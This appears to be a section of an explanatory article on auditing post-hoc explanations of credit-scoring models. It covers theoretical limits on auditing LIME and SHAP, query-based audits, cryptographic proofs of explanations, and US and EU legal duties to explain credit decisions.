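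This auditor can test an applicant's explanation only by finding other people in the sample who fall inside her region and comparing gₓ with the decisions they got. The number of such people depends on the local mass, the share of real data that falls inside the region.

The auditor could be a consumer group whose members pool their refusal letters. The group would know even less than the framework assumes, because a LIME printout doesn't state the region its explanation covers. SHAP doesn't fit the framework, because it is unclear what region or local classifier a list of Shapley values corresponds to.

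The auditor's estimate counts as accurate if

L_γ(1+ε₁) − ε₂ ≤ estimate ≤ L_γ(1−ε₁) + ε₂

The thresholds γ(1+ε₁) and γ(1−ε₁) are slightly above and below γ. With γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.1, the auditor may count an explanation with a local loss between 0.09 and 0.11 as either good or bad. The other tolerance, ε₂, is the permitted error in the share.

### Why small regions are hard to audit

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's Theorem 4.1 is a lower bound on the data this auditor needs. For any auditor, there is a model and an explainer whose smallest local mass is λ, such that the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least 1/3 whenever

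n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)), with ε = max(ε₁, ε₂)

The constants c₀ and c₁ don't depend on the model or the data. When ε is small, the amount of data needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The theorem requires both tolerances to be below 1/48, γ below 1/3, and λ below ε₂². It holds for nearly any data that include a continuously measured feature, so the difficulty doesn't come from an unusual population.

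A small example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose two banks divide their applicants into thousands of small groups, and each bank explains a decision by saying that it lends to everyone in the applicant's group. This is false for 8% of the people in every group at bank A, and for 16% of the people in half the groups at bank B, where it is true for everyone in the other half. With γ = 0.1, none of bank A's explanations are bad, while half of bank B's are. An auditor who sees one person from each group can't tell the banks apart, because the error rate is 8% at both. If the auditor saw two people from each group, the explanation would be false for both people in 0.64% of bank A's groups and 1.28% of bank B's, so a large enough sample would reveal the difference.

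The proof uses two banks that are much harder to distinguish. The probability of any pattern of errors among k people in a group is a polynomial of degree k in the group's error rate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg therefore choose two lists of error rates with the same average, the same average square, and so on up to a high power. With both tolerances at 0.01, that power is 23, so an auditor who sees 23 people from every group still learns nothing about which list the bank used. Yet 50% of the explanations are bad at one bank and about 54% at the other. To learn anything, the auditor needs at least 24 people from the same group, which is unlikely when each group is a tiny share of the population.

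For example, the local mass is one in a million in the earlier case of ten quartile bins. With both tolerances at 0.01, the constants in the printed proof guarantee failure for samples of up to about 12,800 applications. Those constants are loose, and repeating the proof's counting step with these numbers raises the figure to about a million. A consumer group that obtained all 200,000 of a bank's applications would still have too few.

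This is a worst-case result. The model in the proof switches between approvals and refusals at random within each group, which a real bank's model is unlikely to do. The theorem shows that no auditor with this access can guarantee an accurate estimate for every model, but it doesn't show that ordinary explanations are this hard to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg go somewhat further, concluding that a collective of users can never guarantee trust in a model.

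The auditor could also use the same data for a less ambitious goal, estimating the average local loss. If every region has a local mass of one in a million, the 200,000 applications contain about 20,000 pairs of people who fall in each other's regions, which is enough to estimate the average to within about a percentage point. But the average is 8% for both bank A and bank B, so the auditor could not tell from it that half of bank B's applicants got bad explanations.

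### How much data is enough

Theorem 4.2 gives an upper bound. The auditor splits the data into two sets and uses the second to test the explanations from the first. For each explanation, the auditor finds the people in the second set who fall inside its region and calculates how often gₓ disagrees with the decisions they got. The estimate is the share of tested explanations whose disagreement rate exceeds γ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the data needed are at most

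1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

The first term is the number of explanations to test, and the second is the number of other applications needed to test them.

Suppose λ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and ε₁ = 0.1. The auditor must measure each local loss to within γε₁ = 0.01, which takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 comparisons. Only one application in a hundred falls inside a given region, so the auditor needs about a million applications. With the constants and logarithms in the printed algorithm, the auditor needs more than five million for ε₂ = 0.1 and 95% confidence.

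This many applications would be enough, but the auditor may not need them all. The lower bound doesn't apply here, because it requires a local mass below about 0.0004. The usual formula for estimating a proportion suggests that about 3,500 comparisons per explanation would be enough when the true loss is near 0.1, which would reduce the total from a million applications to roughly 350,000. But for a local mass of one in a million, the second term is ten billion applications, more than the world's population.

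### An auditor who can query the model

A regulator who can run f on any input doesn't have to wait for suitable applicants to appear. To estimate one explanation's local loss to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality (a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true average) gives

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 738

This number of queries is enough for any model, number of features or region size. The table compares it with the average number of past applications an auditor without query access would have to collect to get 738 people inside the same region.

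| Local mass | Past applications needed | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7,380 | 738 |
| 1% | 73,800 | 738 |
| One in a million | 738 million | 738 |

The regulator can therefore check one applicant's explanation with few queries, even when doing so is practically impossible for a consumer group. It could estimate the share of bad explanations to within ten percentage points by repeating the test for 185 randomly chosen applicants, using about 137,000 queries in total.

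Even with query access, the regulator needs test inputs that resemble the people who would actually fall in the region, because the local loss concerns real applicants. The bank could also let the regulator query a different model from the one it uses for decisions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg recommend a third-party auditor with more access, perhaps to the model's parameters or training data, but don't specify exactly what access is needed.

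An auditor who can choose queries can also test the model directly. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) considers whether changing one feature, such as a postcode, ever changes the decision. The auditor can check this by submitting random pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. If the decision differs in at least 1% of such pairs, a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of including one where it differs. This test works for any kind of model and requires no explanations.

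Explanations can sometimes make the test much faster. Yadav and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, one counterfactual (the closest input with the opposite decision) is enough. It lies in the direction of the classifier's weights from the original input, so its postcode differs from the original exactly when postcode has a non-zero weight. Anchors, which describe a region where the decision stays the same, may not help in the worst case, but typical anchors substantially reduced the number of queries in the paper's experiments. These results assume that the bank answers truthfully.

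### When attributions are no better than guessing

Even a correctly computed explanation may not answer an outsider's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies attribution methods that, like SHAP and Integrated Gradients, are complete (the attributions add up to f(x) minus a baseline) and linear (the explanation of a sum of models is the sum of their explanations). It proves that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The result applies to local behaviour, to finding features the model shouldn't rely on, and to advising people how to change a decision.

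A model with one feature shows how completeness can cause this. Suppose a bank's model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.71, when the average is 0.60. SHAP must then give income an attribution of +0.11, whether a small pay rise would increase her score or reduce it. If the two cases were equally likely, someone who used the attribution to predict the direction would be right only half the time.

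Because SHAP is linear, the problem extends to models with many features. Suppose the bank adds a term to its model that depends only on income, equals zero at the applicant's income, averages zero over all applicants, and slopes steeply downwards at her income. SHAP assigns this term zero attribution for her prediction, so her attributions don't change, but a pay rise that used to help her could now hurt her. This problem arises only if the model class is rich enough to contain such terms. If an outsider knew that the bank's model was linear, the attributions would be much more informative.

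The theorem doesn't cover LIME directly, because LIME isn't complete. Its weights don't have to add up to f(x) minus a baseline, since g can differ from f even at x, as it did for the strict lender. LIME's feature selection also breaks linearity, since adding two models can change which features it keeps.

LIME can still fail in much the same way. With its default bins and enough samples, its weights all stay the same if the model gains a term that depends only on income and averages zero within every income bin, however steep that term is at the applicant's income.

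Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task concretely, and they find that running the model repeatedly can then outperform many complex attribution methods. For example, someone with query access can check whether earning £1,000 more would raise the applicant's score by adding £1,000 to her income in the input and running f once.

### Cryptographic proof of a LIME explanation

A bank may refuse to reveal its model but still want to show that it hasn't tampered with its explanations. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs for this. Such a proof lets the bank show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data it used.

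The bank first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which binds it to one set of model parameters without disclosing them. It can commit to LIME's settings in the same way or make them public. For each applicant, it then supplies a prediction, an explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model and the stated version of LIME. The bank can't secretly use one model for decisions and a less objectionable one for explanations, change the model after an audit, or change LIME's settings for an awkward case.

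The proof checks a limit on how far the reported weights could be from the best ones, which takes less computation than repeating LIME's regression. Yadav and colleagues tested the method on three datasets with small neural networks and random forests. For standard LIME on the neural networks, generating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes, checking it took at most 0.12 seconds, and the proof was no larger than about 13 kilobytes. An applicant could check a proof this small on her own, without collecting other people's explanations.

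The proof certifies that the bank ran the stated algorithm correctly, but not that the explanation is locally faithful. If LIME fits the bank's model poorly, with an R² of 0.3, the explanation still gets a valid proof. Yadav and colleagues measured fidelity in separate experiments, by comparing the surrogate's predictions with the model's in a region around each input, and found no large differences between the versions of LIME they tried. The proof for an individual applicant doesn't include this comparison.

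Before making the commitment, a dishonest bank could also choose a kernel width that hides an embarrassing feature, or a model that detects LIME's unrealistic copies and treats them differently from real applications. Every later proof would still be valid, so an outsider would need to agree to the settings in advance and test the committed model. In principle, the bank could also prove the surrogate's error on fresh samples, though this would require more computation.

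### Legal duties to explain

US lenders must give a refused applicant specific reasons under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. In *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (Circular 2022-03, 2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they must be able to validate the accuracy of any post-hoc approximation they use to explain a model, and warned that this may not be possible with less interpretable models.

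The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The agency said it wanted to keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final". CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* gives the same date. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the agency issued similar guidance in May 2026 as Circular 2026-03. But the column, in a mortgage trade publication, cites no official text, so it is weak evidence that the guidance has returned.

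The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so the withdrawal didn't remove it. According to National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the core changes to Regulation B in April 2026 concerned disparate impact, statements that discourage applicants, and special purpose credit programmes, rather than this duty.

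The circular says the rules require a lender's reasons to accurately reflect the factors it scored and to include every principal one. It isn't enough to tell an applicant only that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

This standard differs from local fidelity. A surrogate with the wrong weights could still identify the right reasons. The earlier surrogate that listed credit history but obscured the effect of age had an R² of 0.96, yet a lender that relied on it could omit a principal reason. Testing whether the surrogate identifies the right features is therefore more relevant to this duty than R² alone.

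Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, when an organisation bases the decision on a high-risk AI system. The organisation must explain the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it, but the article doesn't set a minimum fidelity for surrogate explanations. The Act lists credit scoring of individuals as a high-risk use. The text adopted in 2024 set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026, but the right may have little practical force until the Act's rules on high-risk systems also apply.

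The EU's data protection law gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025 in case C-203/22, in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different might be.

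Anyone who can query the model can check that kind of statement with one run on the changed data. The Court also held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The applicant might still be unable to test the explanation, but an authority that also obtained query access could do so with a few hundred queries.
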